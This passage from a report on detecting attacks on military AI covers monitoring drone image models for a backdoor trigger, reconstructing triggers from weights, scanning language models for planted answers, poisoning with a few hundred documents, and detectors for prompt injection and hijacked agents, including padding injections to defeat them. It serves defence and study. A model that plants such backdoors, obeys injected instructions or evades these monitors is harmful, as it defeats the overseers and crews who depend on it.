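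The real false-alarm rate will be higher, because images aren't fully independent. If a drone circles one muddy lorry and takes 12 pictures, the model may get all 12 wrong for the same reason. The analysts can reduce this problem by sampling vehicles instead of frames and spreading the sample across flights. They should also set the normal error rate from their own records and revise it as conditions change. If winter raises that rate from 5% to 6%, the same rule will give a false alarm about one day in ten.

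The rule is slow to catch smaller changes. An attack that raises the rate from 5% to 7% adds only four disagreements a day, and the unit would catch it on 24% of days. Lowering the threshold would catch such attacks sooner but cause more false alarms.

Cumulative-sum monitoring deals with this by remembering earlier days. The unit subtracts 12, which is halfway between the normal ten and the suspected 14, from each day's count and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the unit resets it to zero:

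S(today) = the larger of 0 and S(yesterday) + today's disagreements − 12

The unit raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. If the counts on four successive days are 15, 13, 16 and 14, the total is 3, 4, 8 and then 10, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day. None of those counts would have set off an alarm under the single-day rule.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to alarm at 7% | Average time to alarm at 10% |
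|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more in a day | 13 days | 2.3 days | 1.1 days |
| 17 or more in a day | 42 days | 4.2 days | 1.3 days |
| 19 or more in a day | 172 days | 9.1 days | 1.6 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 10 | About 200 days | 5.4 days | 1.8 days |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since both rules give a false alarm about twice a year. The cumulative sum catches the smaller change nearly four days sooner but reacts more slowly to a large one. If the rate jumps to 10%, it raises an alarm on the first day only about 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the rule of 17. The cumulative sum also does badly against an attack that lasts only a day, because the total falls again afterward.

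The unit can run both rules on the same counts without needing more labels, if it accepts a false alarm about every five weeks. The last day the running total stood at zero also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, so the staff can start with the reports from that day onwards.

Neither rule helps if the enemy saves the attack for one important morning, because the analysts would find the wrong labels only that evening.

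### A trigger in one image in a thousand

Counting errors is a poor way to detect the backdoor described earlier, which makes the model label vehicles with an orange square on the roof as ambulances. A vehicle with the square appears in the analysts' random sample about once every five days. Even if they catch the wrong label every time, the expected number of disagreements rises only from 10 a day to 10.2, and the chance of an alarm under the rule of 17 rises from 2.4% to 2.8%.

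The cumulative sum doesn't help much either, because the daily count normally varies by about plus or minus 3 and the backdoor adds only 0.2. To distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence (a gap of three standard errors), the analysts would have to check about 470,000 images, which would take more than six years at 200 a day.

Analysts would find more of the false labels if they took 20 of their daily images from those that the model labelled "ambulance". Suppose 1% of images show real ambulances and 0.1% show vehicles with the orange square. About one "ambulance" label in eleven is then false, so the analysts would see nearly two false labels a day instead of one every five days. They would probably notice within the week that every mislabelled vehicle has an orange square.

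The unit doesn't know which label the enemy has chosen, so it would have to sample images from every label, with more from the labels that make crews hold fire. This leaves fewer images for measuring the overall error rate. If the enemy hasn't yet used the trigger, there is nothing for a live monitor to find, so the unit also needs to examine the model offline.

### Known test cases

A drone can run its model on a few dozen stored images before each flight and compare the answers with the ones it gave at acceptance. The same weights on the same computer should give almost exactly the same scores every time, so a change of even a few points suggests that someone has altered the model or the software around it, or that the hardware is failing. This check can catch problems that a hash misses, such as a bad update to the program that resizes images before the model receives them.

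It misses evasion, and anything that was already wrong at acceptance, since the stored answers came from the same model.

The enemy can recover the images from a crashed drone, so the unit should never put its private test set on board. The drone could carry a disposable set instead, which the unit changes every few weeks. Crews can also fly over one of their own vehicles on the way out and check how the model labels it. This takes a minute and tests the camera as well as the model.

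Staff can do something similar with a language model that summarises captured files. They might plant a harmless document with a hidden instruction, such as to end the summary with a certain word, and see whether the model follows it. A second planted document could contain a fact that belongs in any good summary, so that staff can check whether the model includes it. Language models often word their answers differently between runs, so staff should repeat each test several times before they draw strong conclusions from a failure. They also have to keep the planted documents out of real intelligence reports.

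### A second model or another sensor

The unit can have two models label the same images and count how often they disagree. This needs no human labels, so it can cover every image instead of 200 a day. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must make different mistakes from the first, just as a replacement for a stolen model must make different mistakes from the stolen one.

Language models can share weaknesses too. NIST analysed attacks on AI agents (language models that act by using software tools) from a competition, and found that some families of attack worked on many models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A unit that uses a small, cheap model to check a large one should therefore expect many attacks on the large model to fool the checker too.

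A different kind of sensor gives more independent evidence. A painted panel may make a tank look like a lorry to a colour camera, but it doesn't hide the engine's heat from a thermal camera. The enemy can respond by adding insulation to a tank or a heater to a decoy, though this costs more than paint. According to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a team that will attack military AI systems to test them must consider effects on multiple sensors. The systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras.

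Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. A tank parked all night is cold and may not show up on a thermal camera, and two cameras on the same drone may not point at exactly the same spot. The unit should measure how often this happens on days with no suspected attack before it sets a threshold for an alarm. If the drone can't carry a second model, staff can run one on the recorded video after landing, which delays the check by a few hours.

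### Checks on documents and tool calls

A prompt injection arrives as text, so a small detector can scan each document before the language model processes it and block anything that looks like a hidden instruction. Agents need the same check on whatever their tools return, such as an email or a page from a database.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless texts by mistake. The best one, Horizon-Labs, caught 82% of injections in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and all of those in a customer service simulation. PIGuard's developers had trained it on material from BIPIA, a third test made of emails, tables and code. It caught 95% of injections in BIPIA but only 2% in AgentDojo.

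False alarms varied just as widely. At its usual setting, PIGuard flagged 30% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a message that a password had been updated, and would have stopped 60% of the tasks. A detector's false-alarm rate on one agent simulation predicted its rate on the other fairly well, but its rate on ordinary prose did not. An intelligence cell should therefore test detectors on its own captured files, in the languages and formats it receives.

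The test needs many harmless files. *PVDetector* (2026), another injection detector, set its threshold on 100 harmless queries so that it flagged no more than 1% of them. But one false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 5%. With ten false alarms in 1,000, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%.

Detection also depends on what the injection is meant to do. An instruction to leave a bridge out of a summary changes how the model does its own task, while an instruction to email a file makes the agent take a new action. On BIPIA, a detector called Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that changed the model's own task. A general-purpose language model caught 1% when asked whether the text was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Liu notes that the wording of the question may explain some of the gap, since it asked about actions. Sheltron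 caught only 20% of the injections in AgentDojo, all of which tried to make the agent take an action. An intelligence cell and a headquarters that uses agents to send messages may therefore need different detectors.

Liu used only fixed, published attacks. An enemy who had a copy of the detector could rewrite an injection until it passed, so the real detection rates would be lower.

Defenders can also look for an attack in the record of what an agent did. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the tool calls after a session ends. One flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of sessions that weren't hijacked. If 20 in every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and only 15 would be real. If one in 1,000 were hijacked, about one alert in 250 would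 be real.

None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another. When the researchers hid the names of the tools to test what happens when an agent gets new ones, the false-alarm rate of the detector described above rose from 19% to 66%. A unit that gives its agent new tools should expect to reset the alarm threshold.

A monitor called AlignmentCheck did much better on the second benchmark. It uses a general-purpose language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. With an open model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, it flagged 88% and 4%. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, about two in three alerts would be false if 2% of sessions were hijacked. That might be acceptable for an agent that handles 100 sessions a day, since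 staff would have only about six alerts to read.

Attackers can exploit what a detector relies on. Several of these detectors relied on the length of the text that tools returned, which an attacker can increase by writing longer injections. Adding 1,200 characters to each injection cut the share that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, and the share that another caught from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still have hijacked the agent, but there's no obvious reason padding would stop them.

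Tool records don't reveal that the summary left out the bridge, because reading a file and writing a summary are what the model is supposed to do. Someone has to compare the summary with the file to catch the omission, which is why the earlier example set aside three hours a day for this.

### Reports from operators

Drone crews and the people who receive their reports can notice things that automatic monitors don't measure. For example, a driver may reach a crossroads and find a tank where the map shows a lorry. If the driver reports this, the unit gets a correct label from the ground, which is better evidence than an analyst's opinion of a blurred picture.

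People mostly report errors they can see. A crew will notice a box drawn around a haystack but not a tank the model failed to box. Officers reading a summary won't notice that it omits a bridge they didn't know about. A count of operator reports will therefore understate how often the model misses objects, which is usually what an enemy wants. The count also falls when crews are busy or have stopped trusting the model, so a week with few reports isn't evidence that the model is working.

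Operators should be able to report a suspected error in seconds. One button could save the image, the time, the model's label and the hash of its weights, and the operator could add a word about what was really there. If a drone is disconnected, the operator may see nothing until it lands, but can then use the same button on the recording. Someone then has to compare the reports. A single report of a mislabelled lorry is probably an ordinary error, but if three crews report mislabelled lorries on the same road in the same week, someone should check the lorries' roofs for markings meant to fool the model.

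### Field evidence and the SABER programme

Nearly all of these detection rates come from public photographs or simulated office work. Researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories where they controlled the conditions, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The Pentagon's SABER programme could provide better evidence because it is building a team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic conditions. The programme's public summary, DARPA's *SABER*, states that the operational risks to such systems "remain largely unknown".

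No results from SABER had been published by October 2026, and the schedule may explain why. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a programme of about two years, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises on ground vehicles and then a similar period on drones. Contractors were still joining in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests, so its work could run into 2028.

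The exercises should produce some evidence about detection as well as attack, because the plan includes baseline measurements for the defending teams. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that sensors, data pipelines and communication links are exposed to attack along with the model. DARPA may never publish the detection rates, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks are most likely to go unnoticed.

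## Examining a suspect model and its data

After an alarm, the unit needs to know whether someone has tampered with the model. A hash comparison quickly shows whether the weights on the drones are the ones the contractor released. Even if the hashes match, the released model may still contain a backdoor, so specialists have to look for one in the weights, the training data or the model's answers. They should work on a copy and keep the original as evidence.

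The methods investigators can use depend on how much of the model and its data they can access. The drone unit's contractor can supply the weights and the training images. An intelligence cell that rents a commercial language model may only be able to send text through the vendor's interface and read the answers.

| What the specialists have | What they can do | Computing | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
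| Weights and some clean inputs | Reconstruct a possible trigger | High | Large, subtle or multiple triggers |
| Weights and similar models for comparison | Analyse the weights statistically | Low, once the other models exist | Backdoors in large models |
| Weights and suspicious inputs | Read the model's internal activations | Moderate | Triggers that nobody has run through the model |
| Training data | Screen it for odd examples | Low to high | Poison that looks ordinary |
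| A vendor's interface | Search for planted answers | High | Backdoors with no fixed answer |

Most public evidence about scanning models comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2020. "Trojan" is another word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, put backdoors in about half of them, and tested scanners on models that the scanners' developers had never seen.

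The programme eventually adopted AUC as its main score for scanners. AUC is the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gets 1.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong label and works backwards to a pattern that would cause it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme. It relies on a backdoor being a shortcut to the wrong label. An attacker would normally have to change a lot of an image of a tank before a model without a backdoor labelled it an ambulance, but a backdoor makes a small patch enough, and the same patch works on lorries and cars too.

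Neural Cleanse, an early method that many later ones build on, would work like this on a model that gives each picture one of ten labels:

1. The specialist collects a few dozen clean images of each kind of vehicle and picks a label to test, such as "ambulance".
2. The program creates a random pattern *p* and a mask *m*. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers that pixel.
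3. It adds the pattern to every image *x*: altered image = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*.
4. It runs the altered images through the model and calculates a score: the average error in reaching "ambulance" + λ × the sum of all the numbers in *m*. The second term penalises large patches, and the specialist chooses λ to set how heavily.
5. It uses the weights to calculate which small changes to *m* and *p* would lower the score, makes them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the score stops falling.
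6. It does the same for the other nine labels and compares the sizes of the ten patches.

Suppose nine of the labels need patches of 300 to 500 pixels, but "ambulance" needs only 30. The specialist should then look at the small patch. It may be a smudge rather than a neat orange square, because the program finds any pattern that activates the shortcut. Staff can still search recorded video for roofs that resemble the smudge and tell crews what to look for.

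The search takes much longer for a model that finds several vehicles in one picture, because the trigger could be anywhere in the scene and affect any of the objects. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model in its first round on such detectors, while existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours on average. A newer scanner, ODSCAN, takes a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of labels that look most likely, makes a few rounds of changes to the patch, and then concentrates on the parts of the image where the model's confidence in the wrong label is highest.

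ODSCAN's developers tested it on 594 detectors, 290 of which had backdoors. It classified 94% correctly on average, compared with 61% for older scanners that the developers had adapted to the task. On NIST's hidden models, it had an AUC of about 0.95 in one round and 0.93 in a harder one with more varied data. NIST ran these tests on data-centre graphics processors, so a unit in the field would probably have to send its model to a laboratory.

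False alarms are hard to avoid because clean models also learn shortcuts. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. In object detectors, a patch that exploits one can succeed more than half the time, while the patches that ODSCAN reconstructs from real backdoors often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these ranges overlap, an examiner can't tell from the success rate alone whether someone planted the weakness.

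One TrojAI team reduced these false alarms with a tool called Ex-Ray. It finds the smallest set of internal signals that, when swapped between images of two classes, also swaps the labels the model gives them. These signals capture the ordinary difference between the classes, such as a lorry and an ambulance. If a reconstructed patch works mainly by changing the same signals, it is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

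A natural weakness should still worry the drone unit, since an enemy who finds it can paint the triggering pattern on a roof. But it isn't evidence that anyone broke into the contractor's server, so the unit shouldn't treat the contractor's other models as compromised.

Trigger inversion also misses some backdoors. It works best when the trigger is small and always the same, and can be less effective when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger resembles ordinary features. A TrojAI team also showed that attackers can train backdoors to evade the usual search without making them less effective.

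### Statistical analysis of weights

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, which can leave a statistical trace. To look for one, a specialist takes many models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the overall spread. The specialist trains a simple classifier on these figures to tell the two groups apart, then runs it on the same figures from the suspect model.

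The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so two models that behave identically can store the same weights in different places. One TrojAI method therefore sorts the weights before comparing them. It can also subtract the weights of a clean reference model, which leaves only what later training changed.

The analysis is quick because the specialist doesn't have to run any images through the model, but the comparison models are hard to get. TrojAI could supply hundreds of examples for an image-classification round, but nobody is likely to have hundreds of clean and backdoored copies of the drone unit's model, and the contractor might need weeks to train them. An alternative is to train several "student" models to copy the suspect model and then look for statistical discrepancies between them and the suspect. Reese and colleagues describe this as one of the most successful methods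 when reference data are scarce.

Examining a suspect model is much easier if the contractor fine-tuned a public model, because the specialist can download the original and compare the two. If the public model already contained the backdoor, though, both copies have it and the comparison won't reveal it. The unit can also compare its May and June versions, but legitimate retraining changes weights too, so a difference between them isn't suspicious in itself.

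Weight analysis works best on small models. In a large network, the changes a backdoor makes are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in billions of weights.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the structure of a network, for example in a modified layer. Most models use well-known published designs, so the specialist can simply compare the suspect model's structure with the published one and ask the contractor to explain any difference.

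### Reading internal activations

Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer while a model processes an input. In one TrojAI study, researchers recorded which parts of image models became active together. In backdoored models, they found strong links between early layers, which respond to simple shapes and colours, and late layers, which determine the label. This is consistent with a shortcut through which the trigger can affect the label without much of the usual processing in between.

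For language models, the TrojAI teams used linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results to get a score that indicates whether the backdoor is active. The probes worked well, often best in the early to middle layers, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the backdoor.

A probe needs labelled examples, so it is more useful for confirming a suspected trigger than for finding an unknown one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to remove this limit by working out what each part of a network does, but they have yet to produce findings that the whole field accepts, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

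If analysts already suspect the orange squares, a simpler first test is to edit the square out of the images in which the model called an armoured vehicle an ambulance, then run them again. If the model now labels the vehicles correctly, the square caused the errors. The square could still be an evasion attack on an intact model, so the analysts should also paste it onto other vehicles and run those images through both the suspect model and one trained on different data. If a plain square causes the same error on nearly every vehicle, but only in the suspect model, it probably activates a backdoor.

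### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is harder with text than with images. A program can change a pixel's color slightly and see whether that helps, but it can't shift a word slightly toward another word, because the result wouldn't be a word. The number of possible phrases is also enormous. A TrojAI team developed a scanner, BAIT, that avoids the problem by searching for the planted answer instead of the trigger.

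Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An attacker who trains a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also makes each token in that sentence more likely to follow the one before. BAIT tests every token in the vocabulary by adding it to the end of each of a set of harmless prompts and recording the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. It then follows several likely continuations. If the added token is the first in the planted sentence, the model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest of the sentence, whatever the prompt. BAIT flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

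BAIT doesn't need the weights, so it can work through a vendor's interface that reveals next-token probabilities. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors. Three were closed OpenAI models that the developers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The planted answers included a line of propaganda and a command to delete a database. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five older methods adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

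It also had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in NIST's hidden test. The test included only 12 models, all built on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and the planted answers were random sentences. The models that armed forces now rent from commercial vendors are generally much larger and newer.

The search takes a lot of computing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, BAIT would need 640,000 predictions just to try each starting token once with each prompt. Detectors in this round took so long to run that evaluators later tried only the best one from each team on other models.

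BAIT looks for a fixed sentence in a model's output, and many useful backdoors don't produce one. An enemy could train a model to leave bridges out of its summaries whenever a file mentions a certain river. The summaries would be worded differently each time, so BAIT would have no sentence to find. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase either. Researchers have edited a language model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, activates the hidden behaviour. This is why Reese and colleagues can report perfect scores on language models and still call such models a "security crisis".

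### Familiar and unfamiliar backdoors

A scanner's published accuracy is usually measured on models much like those its developers used to build it. NIST tested how much this matters by running scanners built for each of three successive rounds of image classifiers on models from the other two. Several scanners that did well in their own round did badly in the others. One team's later scanners worked on a wider range of models, but even these did worse on one of the earlier rounds.

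Some scanners transfer well. A scanner built for software agents that move through a simple game had an AUC of 0.99 on the original game and 0.98 on a randomised version without adjustment. The two games were closely related, however. The scanner examines how the agent weighs dangers such as lava, and this weighing doesn't depend on the trigger or the layout.

Most researchers study backdoors whose triggers work nearly every time, but an enemy with ten armoured vehicles might be satisfied if half of them passed as ambulances. To test scanners on these weaker backdoors, evaluators collected question-answering models whose triggers were much less reliable than those in the official test. Most scanners did almost as well on these models, with AUC typically falling by less than 0.05.

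The result was very different for the larger language models. In the official test, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams had perfect scores. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, those teams' scanners had widely varying scores, and the worst did no better than guessing. This is a small sample, but it shows that a perfect score can depend on the attacker having made the trigger reliable.

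Scanners were also very sensitive to how a model was trained, including the number of passes through the data and the size of each weight adjustment. A specialist should therefore use several scanners that work in different ways. In TrojAI, combinations of scanners from different teams did better than combinations from a single team.

### Screening the training data

If the unit has the training data, it can search it directly for poisoned images. The component records may show which images came from a suspect source, and analysts can relabel a sample of those without seeing the original labels. But a contractor with a million images can't have people check them all, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

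At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues studied this for military vehicles in *AutoDetect* (2025). They couldn't find a large public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images online and labelled the 2,438 vehicles in them as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks.

Their detector looks for the small patches that an attacker might add to training images as a trigger. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a large public set of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but does worse on things it has rarely seen, such as a garish square.

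To check an image, AutoDetect shrinks it to 320 by 320 pixels, rebuilds it, and measures the error at every pixel. It then slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the image and calculates the average error at each of the 87,616 possible positions. The highest average is the image's score. Because of the averaging, a badly rebuilt patch that fills the window raises the score much more than a single badly rebuilt pixel does. AutoDetect compares the score with errors from a small set of images known to be clean, and flags the image if the score is above a chosen threshold. The researchers suggest setting the threshold at or above the 95th percentile of the clean errors.

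The researchers tested AutoDetect on two public datasets and their own, using a clean and a patched copy of each image. The AUC is the chance that a patched image scores higher than a clean one.

| Method | Everyday photographs (MS COCO) | Everyday photographs (VOC2007) | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | Not tested |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
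| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |

TRACE's figures come from its own developers, and the method needs the trained model as well as the images. PAD, the slow patch defence from the earlier comparison of live detectors, did well on the military images, but Liezenga and colleagues ran it on only a tenth of the largest dataset because the whole set would have taken more than a week to process. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where cameras are used to find scratches on nearly identical products. Three other factory-inspection methods did no better than guessing on everyday photographs, probably because ordinary scenes vary too much.

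AutoDetect classified 95% of the VOC2007 images correctly, but that test had equal numbers of clean and patched images. Suppose the contractor has 10,000 images, 100 of them patched, and AutoDetect misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 590 images, and 95 of those would be patched. People could check 590 images in a day or two, so AutoDetect would be worth running even though most of its alerts would be false.

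AutoDetect does badly on small patches. With the standard window, its AUC was 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.50 for those 10 pixels wide. A smaller window raised these to 0.83 and 0.63. An orange square on the roof of a lorry, seen from a drone, might be only a few pixels wide once AutoDetect has shrunk the image. The pattern also matters. A picture of a banana with a white border was harder to find than a checkerboard.

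Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge other limits. AutoDetect needs some clean images from the same field, though 99 were enough for the military dataset, and people can check that many by hand. That dataset is small and mostly shows vehicles from the ground rather than the air. The researchers also added the patches digitally, so they don't know how well the method would find a painted panel in a real photograph. They expect it to do badly against poison that doesn't use patches, so it would probably miss the launchers under lorry-shaped covers.

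### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Liezenga and colleagues also tested how well the attack itself works. They added a patch to some of the training images, relabeled the vehicles in them as "military truck", and trained two widely used detectors. They then measured how often the patch produced the wrong label in new images. On clean images, they calculated an F1 score, which combines missed and wrong detections into one figure out of 100. The table shows the results for the newer detector, YOLOv10, across nine patch sizes.

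| Training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | Not applicable |
| 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

An attack that has to poison 30% or 40% of the data is hard to hide. Anyone who looked through the images would see the patches, and an ordinary acceptance test would reveal the drop in accuracy. The poisoned models also mislabelled clean images as military trucks about as often as patched ones, and sometimes more often. They may have learned little about the patch and just learned the wrong labels.

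*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, appears to show the opposite. The researchers found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Larger models got more data, at about 20 tokens per weight. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and trained 72 models in all.

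The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at all four model sizes with 250. It worked almost equally well on the largest model and the smallest, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Anthropic describes the experiment as one with simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. But in two further experiments, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

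The TNO result looks less different in absolute numbers. The whole military dataset has 1,456 images, so 30% to 40% of it is at most about 440 to 580 images, which is similar to the 250 to 500 documents in the language study. The percentages are far apart mostly because the military dataset is much smaller than the language dataset.

The experiments also differ in ways that probably matter. The language attack used an exact phrase to trigger gibberish, a drastic change that a model can learn without understanding the text. The TNO detector had to learn that a partly transparent patch changed the label of vehicles elsewhere in the picture. In an earlier study on larger public datasets, the same attack succeeded 49% to 76% of the time with 30% of the images poisoned, so detectors may be harder to backdoor this way. Neither team tested whether a few hundred images could poison a military detector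 trained on a million. Until someone does, a contractor shouldn't assume that poisoning such a detector would take 300,000 images.

So few poisoned documents are hard to find by screening the text. If the documents in the largest model's training data averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and the 250 poisoned ones would be roughly one in a million. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A filter could easily catch pages of random tokens, but poison written in fluent German or English would be much harder to detect.

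### What a clean scan shows

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it "intractable" to rule out a backdoor by testing every possible trigger. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^100 possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tested a billion patterns every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. That covers only one position in one image and leaves out colours, larger shapes, and triggers such as a type of weather or a combination of two vehicles.

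Trigger inversion avoids this problem by using the model's responses to guide the search towards a likely pattern, so it may find a backdoor after examining a tiny fraction of the possibilities. But it can't prove that the unexamined possibilities contain no backdoor. A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner is good at finding, but very weak evidence about other kinds.

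How much a clean scan should reassure the unit also depends on what else the unit knows. Suppose the break-in at the contractor gives the drone model a 20% chance of containing a backdoor. If a scanner that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models finds nothing, that chance falls to about 3%. But if the enemy used an unfamiliar type of backdoor that the scanner catches only 10% of the time, the chance stays at 20%, because the scanner flags models with that backdoor no more often than clean ones. If the scanner does raise an alarm, and the 90% detection rate applies, the chance of a backdoor rises to about 69%.

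The specialists can find out which case is closer to the truth by testing their scanner on a backdoor planted for the purpose. The National Academies recommend a similar test for live monitors, in which testers simulate a backdoor attack and check that the monitor detects it. To test a scanner, the contractor would train a copy of the drone model to label any vehicle with an orange square as an ambulance, then give it to the specialists mixed in with several clean copies. If they can't pick it out, their failure to find a backdoor in the real model is very weak evidence that it has none. They should repeat the test with smaller squares and less reliable triggers, because a real attacker may have chosen those to avoid detection.

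Since no scan can cover every trigger, the National Academies mainly emphasize making backdoors hard to plant by keeping adversaries away from data and models. They also recommend red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack the system, and monitoring for declining performance during operations. Such monitoring helps mainly when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse, so it would do little against the orange square.

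## Deciding whether to keep using the system

A commander usually has to decide what to do with a suspect model long before specialists finish examining it. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies, writes that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment for handling it during those weeks. The drone unit's plan also has to cover the first hour, because crews may be acting on the model's labels while the commander is still reading the alarm.

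### Finding the likely cause

The unit first needs a rough diagnosis, because snow and a tampered file require different responses. The cause may be an attack, a fault, drift or bad source data. With bad source data, the model works properly but relies on a record that is wrong or out of date.

Most known AI failures involved no attacker. In 2021 In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI analysed 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021. According to Brennen, 95% involved no attacker, which leaves only eight or nine attacks. That count is probably too low, because a successful backdoor, unlike a car crash, may leave nothing for a journalist to notice. The incidents also predate ChatGPT, and a unit at the front has a more determined enemy than most owners of AI systems. The 95% figure is a good reason to check ordinary causes early, but it isn't the probability that the unit's own alarm is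 false.

The unit should copy the alarm, the inputs and the logs before anyone restarts the system. It can then work through these checks, starting with the quickest. The times are rough estimates for a small unit.

| Check | Time | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same input again | Seconds | If an image model's answer changes, the computer may be failing. Language models vary anyway |
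| Compare the hashes of the weights and settings with the recorded ones | Minutes | A mismatch means tampering or an unrecorded update. The contractor should know if it sent one |
| Run the stored test cases | Minutes | If the hashes match but the answers have changed, suspect the surrounding software or the hardware |
| List what else changed, such as the weather, camera, route or software | Under an hour | If errors of many kinds began with the change, suspect drift or a fault |
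| Trace a wrong output to the records behind it | About an hour | An old record suggests bad source data. A recent edit that nobody can explain suggests poisoning |
| Sort the errors by label, place and object | An hour or two | Errors that help the enemy, all on one road or one label, suggest an attack |
| Try another sensor and a model trained on different data | Hours | If both models fail, suspect the scene. If only one fails, suspect that model |
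| Ask the contractor and other units for logs and similar reports | Hours to days | Errors that began everywhere after one update suggest a bad or tampered release |

The unit can stop early if a check gives a clear answer. For example, if the hashes don't match and the contractor sent no update, the unit can ground the drones without studying the weather. But the first three checks would miss a backdoor planted before acceptance, so the unit should keep investigating even if they find nothing. Two causes can also occur together, since the enemy may choose a snowy week for an attack.

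### Three failures and their disputed causes

A US Navy drone boat accident in 2025 shows how a fault could be mistaken for sabotage, since an intruder in control of the boat could have caused the same accident. On 23 June a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a California harbour when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* was the first public report. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) attributes the acceleration to an inadvertent command. The crews had put the drones' engines in neutral and turned off the drones' autonomy mode, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

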